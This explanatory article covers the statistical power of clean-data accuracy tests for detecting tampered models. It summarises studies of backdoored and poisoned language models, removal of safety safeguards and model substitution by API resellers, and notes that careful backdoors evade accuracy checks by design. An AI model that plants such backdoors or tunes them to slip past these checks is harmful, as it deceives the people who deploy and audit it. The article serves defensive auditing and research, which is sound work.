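# Statistical power for detecting small accuracy losses in tampered models with clean test data

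## What does it mean to test a model for tampering with clean data?

A tampered model is a machine-learning model whose weights, training data or serving set-up someone has changed without the user's knowledge. The change may plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input (the trigger) sets off, or it may replace the model the user asked for with a cheaper one. One simple check is to compare the suspect model's accuracy on clean test data, meaning ordinary labelled items that contain no trigger, with that of a reference model known or assumed to be untampered. The difference between the two models' true accuracies is the accuracy gap. This gap is often so small that chance variation in the test items can hide it, so the value of the check depends on its statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a gap of a given size when one exists.

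Suppose a user downloads a classifier whose developer reports an accuracy of 90%. The user tests it on 1,000 clean items and gets 892 correct answers, or 89.2%. That is eight fewer than expected at 90% accuracy, and the user has to decide whether anything is wrong.

People who want to test a model for tampering differ in what they have to work with. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) gives the example of a phone app user who never sees the classifier's training data but may well have labelled images to test it on. Customers of an API, a service that runs the model on the provider's machines, don't even have the weights. They pay for a model by name and receive only text, as *API-TAIL* (2026) describes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 unofficial resellers of API access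 through 187 research papers. It then tested 24 model endpoints at three of the resellers, using a method that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions, and 11 failed to match the advertised model. Auditors may have the weights but little else. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes an auditor who has neither the training data nor a trusted reference model, and who doesn't know the trigger or whether anyone has poisoned the model.

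These people usually lack a provenance record, a trustworthy account of where the model came from and who has altered it since. But they can usually get labelled data. The model's accuracy on that data is easy to measure and can often be compared with a published figure.

### How far a score strays by chance

Accuracy is the proportion of items the model answers correctly. The user in the example cares little about these 1,000 items themselves, which stand in for all the items of the same kind that the model will be given. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on a fixed list of questions benchmark accuracy and performance across the broader universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score.

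The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from one draw to the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a very large unseen population. If *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of independent items, the standard error is then

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.90 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.09/1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or about 0.95 percentage points. The user's shortfall of 0.8 points is smaller than that.

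A 95% confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range, from 1.96 standard errors below the measured score to 1.96 above it. At the measured 89.2%, the standard error is 0.98 points, so the interval runs from 87.3% to 91.1%. That range includes the developer's 90%, but it also includes 88%, which would be a real loss.

A hypothesis test is a way to decide whether to reject a null hypothesis, here that the model's true accuracy is 90%, by measuring how unusual the data would be if it were true. The score is 0.8/0.95 = 0.84 standard errors below 90%, and about 40% of the area under a normal curve lies at least that far from the centre, counting both sides. The p-value is therefore 0.40, meaning that if the true accuracy were 90%, about two in five test sets would give a score at least this far from 90%.

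The p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis, so it cannot be the probability of that hypothesis. A p-value of 0.40 therefore does not mean the model has a 40% chance of being untampered. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this reading among the common mistakes. They also warn against taking a large p-value as proof of no difference, since the same data may fit many other hypotheses, including the 88% in the user's interval.

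They also point out that a p-value depends on every assumption behind it. Here, the test assumes that the user's items are a random draw from the same population as the developer's, that their labels are correct, and that both parties prompt and score the model in the same way. It also assumes that the developer's 90% is exact, though that figure is probably a measurement with its own error. A very small p-value would mean that the data fit this whole set of assumptions badly, but the user couldn't tell from it which one had failed. For example, a model that nobody has tampered with can score low because the user's test items are harder.

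### Two errors and what they cost

Before looking at the data, the user fixes a false-positive rate α, the probability of reporting a difference when there is none. With α at 5%, the cut-offs lie 1.96 standard errors either side of 90%, so the user reports a difference at 881 correct answers or fewer, or at 919 or more. The score of 892 is between these cut-offs, so the model passes.

The rule can flag a model whose accuracy really is 90% (a false positive, or type I error) or pass a model whose accuracy is something else (a false negative, or type II error). Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative, or 1 − β, where β is the probability of making one. Power depends on how far the model's true accuracy is from 90%. If the true accuracy were 87%, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be 1.06 points, and the lower cut-off of 88.14% would lie 1.07 standard errors above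 the true value. About 86% of a normal curve lies below that point, so the test would catch a three-point loss about that often. The same calculation for a one-point loss gives 19%. A pass on 1,000 items is therefore fair evidence against a three-point loss but almost none against a one-point loss.

Significant results from underpowered tests also tend to exaggerate the true effect, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) note in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a study of accuracy comparisons in language processing. In the example, the user detects a loss only if the score is 88.1% or lower, so a true loss of one point will look like at least 1.9 points whenever the user detects it.

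By convention, researchers set α at 5% and aim for 80% power, though neither number has a deep justification. Arslan and Zenker (2024), in *Cohen's Convention, the Seriousness of Errors, and the Body of Knowledge*, trace the 5% to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1925 called it convenient because it falls at nearly two standard deviations. The 80% comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who explains in *A Power Primer* (1992) that a substantially lower value would risk too many misses and a substantially higher one would require more data than investigators can usually collect. These conventions allow a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-positive rate, and Cohen accepted the implication that a false positive is about four times as serious as a miss.

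That ratio suits a researcher who fears filling the literature with false discoveries. Arslan and Zenker argue that it fails where a miss is worse than a false alarm, as when an inspector overlooks a defect in an aeroplane engine or a doctor clears a patient with a dangerous contagious infection. Someone who checks models for tampering is often closer to the inspector, because putting a tampered model to work is worse than rejecting a sound one or spending days on an investigation that finds nothing. But false alarms add up. A team that screens 200 untampered models a year at α = 5% should expect about ten of them. For a customer who means to accuse a supplier in public, a false alarm may well be the worse error.

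So a defender has reason to choose the false-alarm rate and the power instead of accepting default values. *API-TAIL*, an audit for substituted models, required a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider tested, and only then compared methods on power. With a fixed set of items, lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the power. If the user in the example lowered the false-alarm rate α from 5% to 1%, the power to catch a three-point loss would fall from 86% to about 70%.

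### Losses and gains

The rule above is a two-sided test, so it can flag a gain as well as a loss. A one-sided test for losses puts the whole 5% on the lower side. Its cut-off is only 1.645 standard errors below 90%, so it flags a score of 884 or fewer and never flags a high score. With 1,000 items and a reference accuracy of 90%, the two rules behave as follows.

| True accuracy of the suspect model | Chance that the two-sided test reports a difference | Chance that the one-sided test reports a loss |
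|---|---|---|
| 93% | 92% | almost 0 |
| 90% (no gap) | 5% | 5% |
| 89% | 19% | 29% |
| 88% | 55% | 67% |
| 87% | 86% | 91% |

The one-sided test is better at detecting losses, so it needs less data for the same power. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives figures for a related task, detecting a difference between two models that produce unsafe answers at rates of 1% and 0.5%. For 80% power, a one-sided test needs about 3,679 prompts per model and a two-sided test 4,670, or 27% more.

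There is a reasonable argument for using a one-sided test. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* (2025) argues that when theory is strong enough to predict a direction, it makes little sense to reserve half of the significance level for the opposite one. Most people would guess that tampering damages a model, which seems to justify predicting a loss of accuracy.

Tampering can also raise a score, because a substitute model may be better at the test. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared deployments that served the declared model with deployments that served another. In one pairing, the substitute scored 100% on the study's tasks and the declared model scored 92.8%. A one-sided test for losses would have missed this substitution however many items it used. (A higher score does not prove tampering, either. One of the resold endpoints that Zhang and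 colleagues examined beat the official version of GPT-5-mini by 1.18 points on a science test, which they attributed to small variations in evaluation or decoding.) A two-sided test is therefore the natural default for someone who wants to know whether the model has changed. A buyer who only wants to know whether the model has become worse can defend a one-sided test, much as *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* defends one for checking whether a drug has more side effects than a placebo.

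The user has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before seeing the data. If the model had scored 883, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.073 and the one-sided p-value 0.037, so a user could have switched to the one-sided test and reported a significant loss. But a user who picks the direction after seeing the score would also have reported a gain if the score had been high, so the real false-positive rate of that procedure is 10%. *Tales of significance* (Bell, 2016) discusses an experiment on the sex ratio of insects in which the researchers made this mistake. They had asked about a change in either direction, found nothing significant, and then switched to a one-sided test.

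### Score, identity and hidden behaviour

A user who suspects tampering may want to know whether the model's accuracy differs from the reference, whether it is a different model from the one promised, or whether it contains hidden behaviour. An accuracy test checks only the first. The answers often differ, so evidence on one question can mislead about another.

A model's score can change even when the model stays the same. Honest API providers differ in how randomly they have the model pick words, how heavily they penalise repetition and what default instructions they add, usually without documenting these choices. *API-TAIL* treats this variation as legitimate, so an audit must tolerate it. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that a difference in accuracy shows that a resold endpoint fails to reproduce the official results, but does not identify the cause or the model behind the endpoint.

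Whether a model substitution visibly lowers accuracy can depend heavily on the test set. In an audit by Zhang and colleagues, one endpoint advertised GPT-4o-mini, but its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They ran Qwen2.5-7B separately to see how well it could pass for GPT-4o-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 42.93%, against 44.61% for the official GPT-4o-mini. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 3.33% against 14.44%.

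Checking whether a system's components have changed doesn't require test items. Su and colleagues compared each component's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the hash in a declared list. This detected every change to a listed component in their main experiment. It also raised an alarm when they rephrased the system's instructions or updated a piece of supporting software, although every decision the system made stayed the same. So a changed component need not mean harm, and only someone who can inspect the components and has a trustworthy list can compare hashes.

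Hidden behaviour is the hardest of the three to detect with clean data, because a backdoor is designed not to change how the model responds to ordinary inputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates this with a model that answers simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, a short phrase in front of the question makes the model agree with whatever the user suggested. Without the phrase, it answers as before, and its clean accuracy stays at about 88%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that testers cannot rely on a drop in test accuracy to detect such attacks.

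Clean data can sometimes provide evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues built roughly 800 backdoored models, some of which deviated strongly on truthfulness benchmarks, and they regard this deviation as a useful signal for a defender. But a difference in score does not show whether a backdoor or harmless retraining caused it. Su and colleagues prove that if tampering does not change the distribution of outputs on the test inputs, no test of those outputs can detect it better than chance, however many items the user collects.

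## How much clean accuracy do tampered models lose?

Recent studies of backdoored language models mostly report accuracy gaps between zero and about three percentage points, and the tampered model often scores slightly higher than the untampered one. Much larger losses occur when the person altering the model doesn't try to preserve its abilities. A test with the 1,000 items from the earlier example would usually detect a three-point loss but would usually miss a one-point loss.

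### Gaps in backdoored language models

The largest set of comparisons comes from Hughes and colleagues, who built roughly 800 backdoored models. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning six language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, which means training the existing models further on new examples. Some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests or label them as safe. Others made it write in a very negative tone, in general or about one famous person. For every configuration, they also fine-tuned a control model on the same data without the poisoned examples, which teach the hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning alone can change a model's scores, so the control separates the effect of the poisoned examples from that of the extra training.

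They tested the models on four multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For every kind of backdoor, average accuracy across the four stayed within roughly 2.5 points of the control, as did the individual scores on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande. Some of these individual scores rose and others fell, as one would expect from noise in fine-tuning.

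On TruthfulQA, by contrast, backdoors that changed the model's tone raised the score by up to 10 points, while backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered it. The benchmark has 817 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is too small for the choice of questions to plausibly explain the largest shift. A tester who looks only at the average of the four benchmarks could still overlook that shift, because a 10-point rise on one benchmark moves the average by only 2.5 points, and a one-sided test for losses would not detect a rise at all.

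*PoisonForge* (2026) found similarly small changes when it compared 12 language models with poisoned versions of them on ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC), HellaSwag and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Across the 36 pairs of scores, the average difference was 1.0 point and the largest was 3.4. This average ignores whether scores rose or fell, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lost. The poisoned model scored higher in 16 pairs, which *PoisonForge* takes as a sign of random fluctuation. That count is close to the 18 expected from chance alone, but it doesn't rule out a small loss hidden by the noise.

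*Winter Soldier* (2025) reports enough detail to check how much of the change in accuracy is noise. It poisoned the data for pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and compared one benign model with three poisoned ones at each of three sizes. Six benchmarks gave 54 comparisons in total. The poisoned model scored lower in 30, higher in 18 and the same in 6, with an average loss of 0.05 points.

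The largest loss was 2.4 points, or 12 answers, on OpenBookQA, a science test with 500 questions. On HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, no score moved by more than 0.4 points. Sampling noise would produce roughly this pattern, since it shrinks as the number of questions grows. MMLU is an exception, since scores moved by up to 2 points on about 14,000 questions. But all the models scored between 24% and 26% on MMLU, about what guessing gives on questions with four options. A model that is guessing has no accuracy to lose, so those scores are not evidence that the poisoning was harmless.

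### What "no significant drop" rests on

Papers on backdoors often report that clean accuracy did not fall significantly. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of test items and training runs compared.

A LoRA adapter is a small file of extra weights that customises a larger model, and users often download them from public collections. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack a language model. Lelle added 15 to 24 poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546 and trained three adapters with different random seeds at each of the ten levels. Over this range, the backdoor's average success rate rose from 31% to 94%, while average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% with no visible trend.

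In a separate series with one adapter per level, an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples scored 94.8% and a clean one 95.7%. Lelle correctly concludes that a defender would see no statistically meaningful difference, but the test set has only 116 items, so the two adapters differ by one answer (110 correct against 111).

A test this small would also pass much worse models. Suppose the defender knew that the clean adapter's true accuracy was exactly 95.7%. The standard error on 116 items would be 1.9 points, so the lower cut-off of a two-sided test would be 92.0%. A suspect adapter would have an 80% chance of scoring below that only if its true accuracy were about 89.6%. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that a test set of a given size detects with the chosen power, is therefore about six points.

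Lelle's other experiments hint at a real, small loss. Three of them compare backdoored adapters with several clean ones:

- For the same base model, Lelle trained adapters with less and with more capacity, using three clean and three backdoored adapters each time. The backdoored ones averaged 1.1 points lower with less capacity and 1.2 points lower with more.
- For a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, four clean adapters averaged 98.1%. Eight of the nine poisoning levels averaged less than that, by up to 1.5 points.
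- For Llama 3.2 1B, three clean adapters averaged 98.0%. The paper gives 94.8% as the average for three backdoored ones, although the individual accuracies it lists average 96.0%. The loss is 3.2 or 2.0 points, depending on which figure is right.

These comparisons are far from independent, because they all use the same 116 items and the nine levels for Qwen 2.5 7B share the same four clean adapters. Still, the tampered models score lower in nearly all of them, and the results are at least as consistent with a true gap of about one point as with no gap.

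*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) likewise reports "no significant difference in capabilities" for a backdoored version of Pythia, an open language model. Its scores on ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag are within 0.3 points of the original's. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, and at Pythia's accuracy of 33%, comparing the two models' scores has 80% power to detect a loss of about 3.8 points. On HellaSwag, the same comparison can detect a loss of about 1.4 points. Comparing the models' answers question by question can detect smaller losses. The reported scores are good evidence against a loss of several points, but not against a loss of half a point.

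It also comes from a single poisoned model. Two models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds will differ in accuracy, and the difference can be as large as the gap a defender is looking for. In Lelle's main experiment, the standard deviation between seeds was below 2 points at every poisoning level, but a single run could still hide or imitate a one-point loss. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has the same limitation in its clean models. They match the poisoned ones at every stage of training, but there is only one of each size.

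### Tampering that damages the model

Some tampering reduces clean accuracy far more. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied ways of removing the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models with public weights. For most combinations of model and method, they tried 40 settings to find the one that made the model most harmful. They measured the loss of accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options.

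Tampering done without regard for accuracy could cause severe damage. One method reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. In an analysis of 48 combinations of model and method, 28 lost at least 10% of their MMLU-Pro score. Most of these also lost at least 10% on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding.

For their main results, Hossain and colleagues kept only settings that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its starting value. A model that starts at 59% could therefore lose up to 5.9 percentage points.

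The contrast with the backdoored models comes partly from the training data. Hughes and colleagues included ordinary examples to preserve their models' behaviour on inputs without the trigger, whereas the malicious fine-tuning in the *TAMPERBENCH* experiments used only harmful examples. Removing safeguards also changes how a model responds to a whole category of ordinary requests. The search for the best setting matters too, because if it rewards harmfulness alone, it can end with a model that has lost much of its earlier knowledge.

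Backdoors can also ruin a model. When Hughes and colleagues tried to make their backdoors harder to detect, every attempt on one 8-billion-parameter model cut its performance by roughly half or more. On HellaSwag, for example, accuracy fell from about 78% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The backdoors also hardly worked, so an attacker would have had no reason to release these models.

A large accuracy loss does not prove that anyone has tampered with a model. One published version of Llama-3-8B, which its developers had modified to resist tampering, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the unmodified model scored about 45%. Hossain and colleagues traced part of this loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

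### Why careful tampering leaves a small gap

A backdoor can lower clean accuracy directly or as a side effect. The direct loss occurs when the hidden behaviour appears by mistake on clean items. If it appears on a share *r* of all clean items, the direct loss is at most *r*, because the behaviour can turn only those answers from right to wrong.

The share of clean prompts that produce the planted output is often tiny. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the planted output appeared in at most 0.02% of responses to the clean prompts of one evaluation, and in none after the models' later stages of training. That could lower accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, or two answers in 10,000. Less precise backdoors affect more clean responses. In the experiments of Hughes and colleagues, models with a backdoor for negative tone used that tone in 1% to 3% of responses without the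 trigger. With the trigger, the rate was 71% to 85% in the four models where the backdoor worked.

Tampering can affect clean accuracy simply because it changes the model's weights. Extra training can make a model a little worse at unrelated tasks, but it can also make it better. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that some of its backdoor training improved the general performance of a Llama 2 model. This helps explain why many studies find both gains and losses in clean accuracy.

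The overall accuracy gap can also look small because the loss falls on a single class of items. This reasoning does not apply when one model is substituted for another, because the gap is then the difference in accuracy between the two models. In the earlier GPT-4o-mini example, that difference was far larger on one test than on another. A quantised copy, which stores the original's weights at lower precision, also has its own accuracy gap from the original.

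### Selection in the published figures

Attackers benefit from preserving clean accuracy because a model that performs like the original is less likely to raise suspicion. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes clean performance among six measures of an attack. Researchers who build tampered models for study also require them to preserve clean accuracy, so the published accuracy gaps come mostly from models that met this requirement.

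This practice predates work on large language models. *Odyssey* (2020), a study of image classifiers, counted an attack as successful only if accuracy on clean images stayed on a par with the clean model's. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), a tool for producing backdoored models, also included high performance on clean test data in its definition of success. *T-Miner* (2021) built at least 40 clean and 40 backdoored text classifiers for each of five tasks and found that the average accuracies of the two groups differed by no more than 0.6 points. Averaging over so many models removes most of the run-to-run variation, so this is one of the firmest measurements of a small gap. But the researchers had set the amount of poison so that the attack worked without affecting clean accuracy, so the small gap was partly a result of that choice.

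The scale of the selection is clearest in a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the programme's datasets contain 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. Another 28,235 models were left over because they missed the accuracy criteria for release or were surplus. The published models are therefore a filtered set, although the combined figure does not show how many models failed on accuracy. The filter was useful because, without it, a method for detecting backdoors might have learned to recognise badly trained models instead.

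A filter on measured accuracy also lets through some models whose true accuracy is lower than their measured accuracy. If Qwen3-8B's starting score of 59% is treated as exact, a tampered version passes the limit that Hossain and colleagues set if it scores at least 53.1% on the 560 questions. A version with a true accuracy of 52%, a loss of seven points, would pass about 30% of the time, because the standard error would be 2.1 points. When it passed, its published loss would be at most 5.9 points.

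Published gaps therefore understate the average accuracy loss from tampering when failed and careless attempts are included. They are a better guide to the loss in models a careful attacker would release, since that attacker can also measure clean accuracy and discard the models that lose too much. Someone choosing a sample size should plan for the small losses a careful attacker would accept, because a test large enough to detect a small loss will detect a large one more easily.

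### Gaps to plan for

One percentage point is a reasonable gap to plan for. It is the average size of the accuracy changes in *PoisonForge* and close to most of the losses Lelle finds when comparing backdoored adapters with several clean ones. Some backdoored models lose less or nothing at all, so a test designed for a one-point gap will miss some of them.

In the table below, a positive gap means the tampered model scored lower. Item counts for public benchmarks are the sizes of their usual test sets.

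| Study | Kind of tampering | Test items | Models compared | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Backdoors added by fine-tuning | Four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA (817) | About 800 backdoored models, with matched clean controls | Average within about 2.5 either way; TruthfulQA gains of up to 10 |
| *PoisonForge* | Poisoned fine-tuning data | ARC-Challenge (1,172), HellaSwag (10,042), MMLU (14,042) | 12 pairs | Average size 1.0, largest 3.4, in both directions |
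| *Winter Soldier* | Poisoned pretraining data | Six benchmarks, from OpenBookQA (500) to MMLU (14,042) | One benign and three poisoned models at each of three sizes | −2.0 to 2.4, average 0.05 |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Poisoned pretraining data | ARC-Challenge (1,172), ARC-Easy (2,376), HellaSwag (10,042) | One poisoned model and the original | −0.2 to 0.3 |
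| Lelle, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Backdoored adapters of lower and higher capacity | 116 | Three clean and three backdoored at each capacity | 1.1 and 1.2 |
| Lelle, Qwen 2.5 7B | Backdoored adapters | 116 | Four clean; one or three backdoored at each of nine levels | −0.2 to 1.5 |
| Lelle, Llama 3.2 1B | Backdoored adapters | 116 | Three clean and three backdoored | 2.0 or 3.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Removal of safeguards, with a 10% limit on relative loss | 560 | Most harmful of up to 40 trials within the limit | At most 5.9 |
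| Hossain and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Removal of safeguards, with no limit | 560 | Most harmful of 40 trials | 41 |

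## How many test items does a two-sided test need?

Two models that are about 90% accurate must each answer about 14,750 test items for a two-sided test to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap in their accuracy. Detecting a half-point gap takes nearly four times as many. The formula behind these figures can also be rearranged to give the smallest gap that an existing benchmark can detect.

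The formula is for an unpaired test, which treats the two models' accuracies as independent estimates. This is the right test when the models answer different items, and it is usually conservative when they answer the same items but only their total scores are available. If their answers to each item are available, a paired test, which compares them item by item, usually needs fewer items.

### From two scores to a sample size

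Suppose the reference model's true accuracy is *p*₁ and the suspect model's is *p*₂, so the gap is δ = *p*₁ − *p*₂. Each model answers *n* items, and the user subtracts one measured accuracy from the other.

The measured difference has a standard error of its own. The variance of each accuracy is the square of its standard error, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The two estimates are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

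√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*).

With 1,000 items per model and accuracies of 90% and 89%, this comes to 1.37 points.

If there is no gap, the measured difference varies around zero and should rarely be significant. A share *q* of the area under a normal curve lies more than *z*(*q*) standard errors above its centre. A two-sided test splits the false-positive rate α equally between losses and gains, so its cut-offs lie *z*(α/2) standard errors either side of zero. At α = 5%, they are 1.96 standard errors from zero.

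If the true gap is δ, the measured difference varies around δ instead. The test detects this gap with probability 1 − β if its cut-off lies *z*(β) standard errors below δ. For 80% power, that distance is 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of the area under a normal curve lies above that point.

The gap must therefore be as wide as the two distances together:

δ = (*z*(α/2) + *z*(β)) × standard error of the difference.

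Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives the number of items per model:

*n* = (*z*(α/2) + *z*(β))² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / δ²

For a two-sided test with the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, the multiplier is (1.960 + 0.842)² = 7.85. If accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, the variances are 0.0900 and 0.0979, so the test needs *n* = 7.85 × 0.1879/0.01² ≈ 14,750 items per model. If the user has to run both models, they need about 29,500 answers.

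Miller derives a more general version that also covers paired tests. The derivation here uses the same standard error whether or not there is a gap, and it ignores the tiny chance that the test shows a gain when there is a loss. These simplifications have little effect on the result. The R function power.prop.test, which Card and colleagues suggest for unpaired comparisons, calculates a separate standard error for the no-gap case and gives 14,751.

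### Why half the gap takes four times the items

The table below applies the formula to a reference accuracy of 90%, with unrounded *z*-values and the result rounded up. The last two columns show how many more wrong answers the suspect model is expected to give than the reference model, and how much that number typically varies by chance (its standard deviation).

| Gap (percentage points) | Items per model | Expected extra wrong answers | Chance variation in that number |
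|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 683 | 34 | 12 |
| 3 | 1,772 | 53 | 19 |
| 2 | 3,839 | 77 | 27 |
| 1 | 14,749 | 147 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 57,760 | 289 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 1,419,070 | 1,419 | 507 |

In every row, the extra wrong answers are 2.8 times the chance variation, which is the ratio that 80% power requires. Four times as many items produce four times as many extra wrong answers, but only twice as much chance variation, because lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel. The ratio therefore doubles. Halving the gap halves it again, so a test for half the gap needs four times the items to get back to 2.8. (The factor in the table is slightly below four because the suspect model's variance also changes a little with the gap.)

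Very small gaps are therefore impractical to detect. In the previous section, the planted output could directly lower one poisoned model's accuracy by at most 0.02 points. Detecting a loss of that size would take about 35 million items per model.

### Baseline accuracy and error levels

The number of items needed also depends on how accurate the models are. The variance *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, so a one-point gap between two very accurate models takes fewer items to detect than the same gap near 50%.

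| Reference accuracy | Items per model for a one-point loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 39,237 |
| 70% | 33,272 |
| 80% | 25,580 |
| 90% | 14,749 |
| 95% | 8,155 |
| 99% | 2,316 |

The easiest items aren't necessarily the best choice for a test. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of errors, and tampering that slightly weakens a model may leave its performance on easy questions almost unchanged. Because the required number of items is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, a large gap usually reduces that number more than a favourable baseline does. In the earlier example of a small open model that could pass for GPT-4o-mini, the gap was 1.7 points on science questions and 11.1 points on competition mathematics. If those were the true gaps, a test would need about 13,700 science questions per model but only about 100 mathematics problems.

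The choice of error levels has a smaller effect. A one-sided test at 5% replaces 1.96 with 1.645, which reduces the factor of 7.85 to 6.18 and the number of items by 21%. Detecting the one-point loss from 90% then takes 11,618 items per model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided test to check whether compression has damaged a model, because they are only concerned with losses.

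Raising the power from 80% to 90%, which halves the miss rate, takes 34% more items, for a total of 19,744. Lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% while keeping 80% power takes 49% more, for a total of 21,945. Either change adds fewer items than reducing the gap the test can detect from one point to 0.8 points.

### What an existing test set can detect

Often the test set already exists and the user wants to know what it can detect. Solving the formula for δ gives the minimum detectable effect:

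δ = (*z*(α/2) + *z*(β)) × √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*)

The suspect model's accuracy *p*₂ depends on δ, so the easiest method is to start with *p*₂ = *p*₁ and then correct *p*₂ using the resulting δ. For 560 items at 50% accuracy, this first gives 2.80 × √(0.50/560), or about 8.4 points. Putting *p*₂ = 41.6% back into the formula gives 8.3 points, and repeating the correction doesn't change this value. The next table gives the corrected values for several public test sets, assuming their items are independent.

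| Test set | Items | Detectable loss from 50% (points) | Detectable loss from 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 164 | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 500 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, subset in *TAMPERBENCH* | 560 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
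| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Only MMLU comes close to reliably detecting a one-point loss, and only for a model that scores about 90%, where its power is 78%. The smaller sets can't reliably detect some losses that researchers accept as harmless. For instance, an unpaired test on the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used would detect the 5.9-point loss they allowed for Qwen3-8B only about half the time.

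Treating the reference model's accuracy as exact makes a test set look more sensitive, because the term *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) disappears and the detectable gap shrinks by a factor of about 1.4. The detectable losses given earlier for the Pythia model, 3.8 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.4 on HellaSwag, assume this. If the reference model's accuracy is also uncertain, they rise to 5.3 and about 2 points.

Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. That advice comes from an example that uses a paired test to detect a three-point gap. The example scores each question by the probability the model gives to the right answer, and these scores vary less than right-or-wrong scores. An unpaired test of right-or-wrong answers needs 4,353 questions per model to detect a three-point loss from 50% accuracy.

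Published comparisons often fall below these limits. Card and colleagues calculate that an unpaired test on SST-2, a sentiment benchmark with 1,821 test items, could detect a gain of 1.34 points over the best model of the time, which scored 97.2%. Papers that claimed a new best result on SST-2 reported an average gain of 0.57 points. A loss from the same 97.2% would have to be larger to be detected, about 1.7 points, because variance increases as accuracy falls towards 50%.

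Even on MMLU, some rankings are uncertain. In the paper on *evalci*, a software library for comparing model scores, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published MMLU accuracies of nine language models with an unpaired test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correcting for 36 comparisons. Without the correction, all three would have been significant at the 5% level, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.03.

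### Items that resemble one another

The *n* in the formula counts independent items, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or one problem in several languages. A model that gets one item in a group right will probably get the others right too, so each extra item in the group adds less information than an unrelated item would.

Statisticians correct for this by multiplying *n* by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which gives the number of grouped items a test needs. Here *m* is the number of items per group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, usually between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical).

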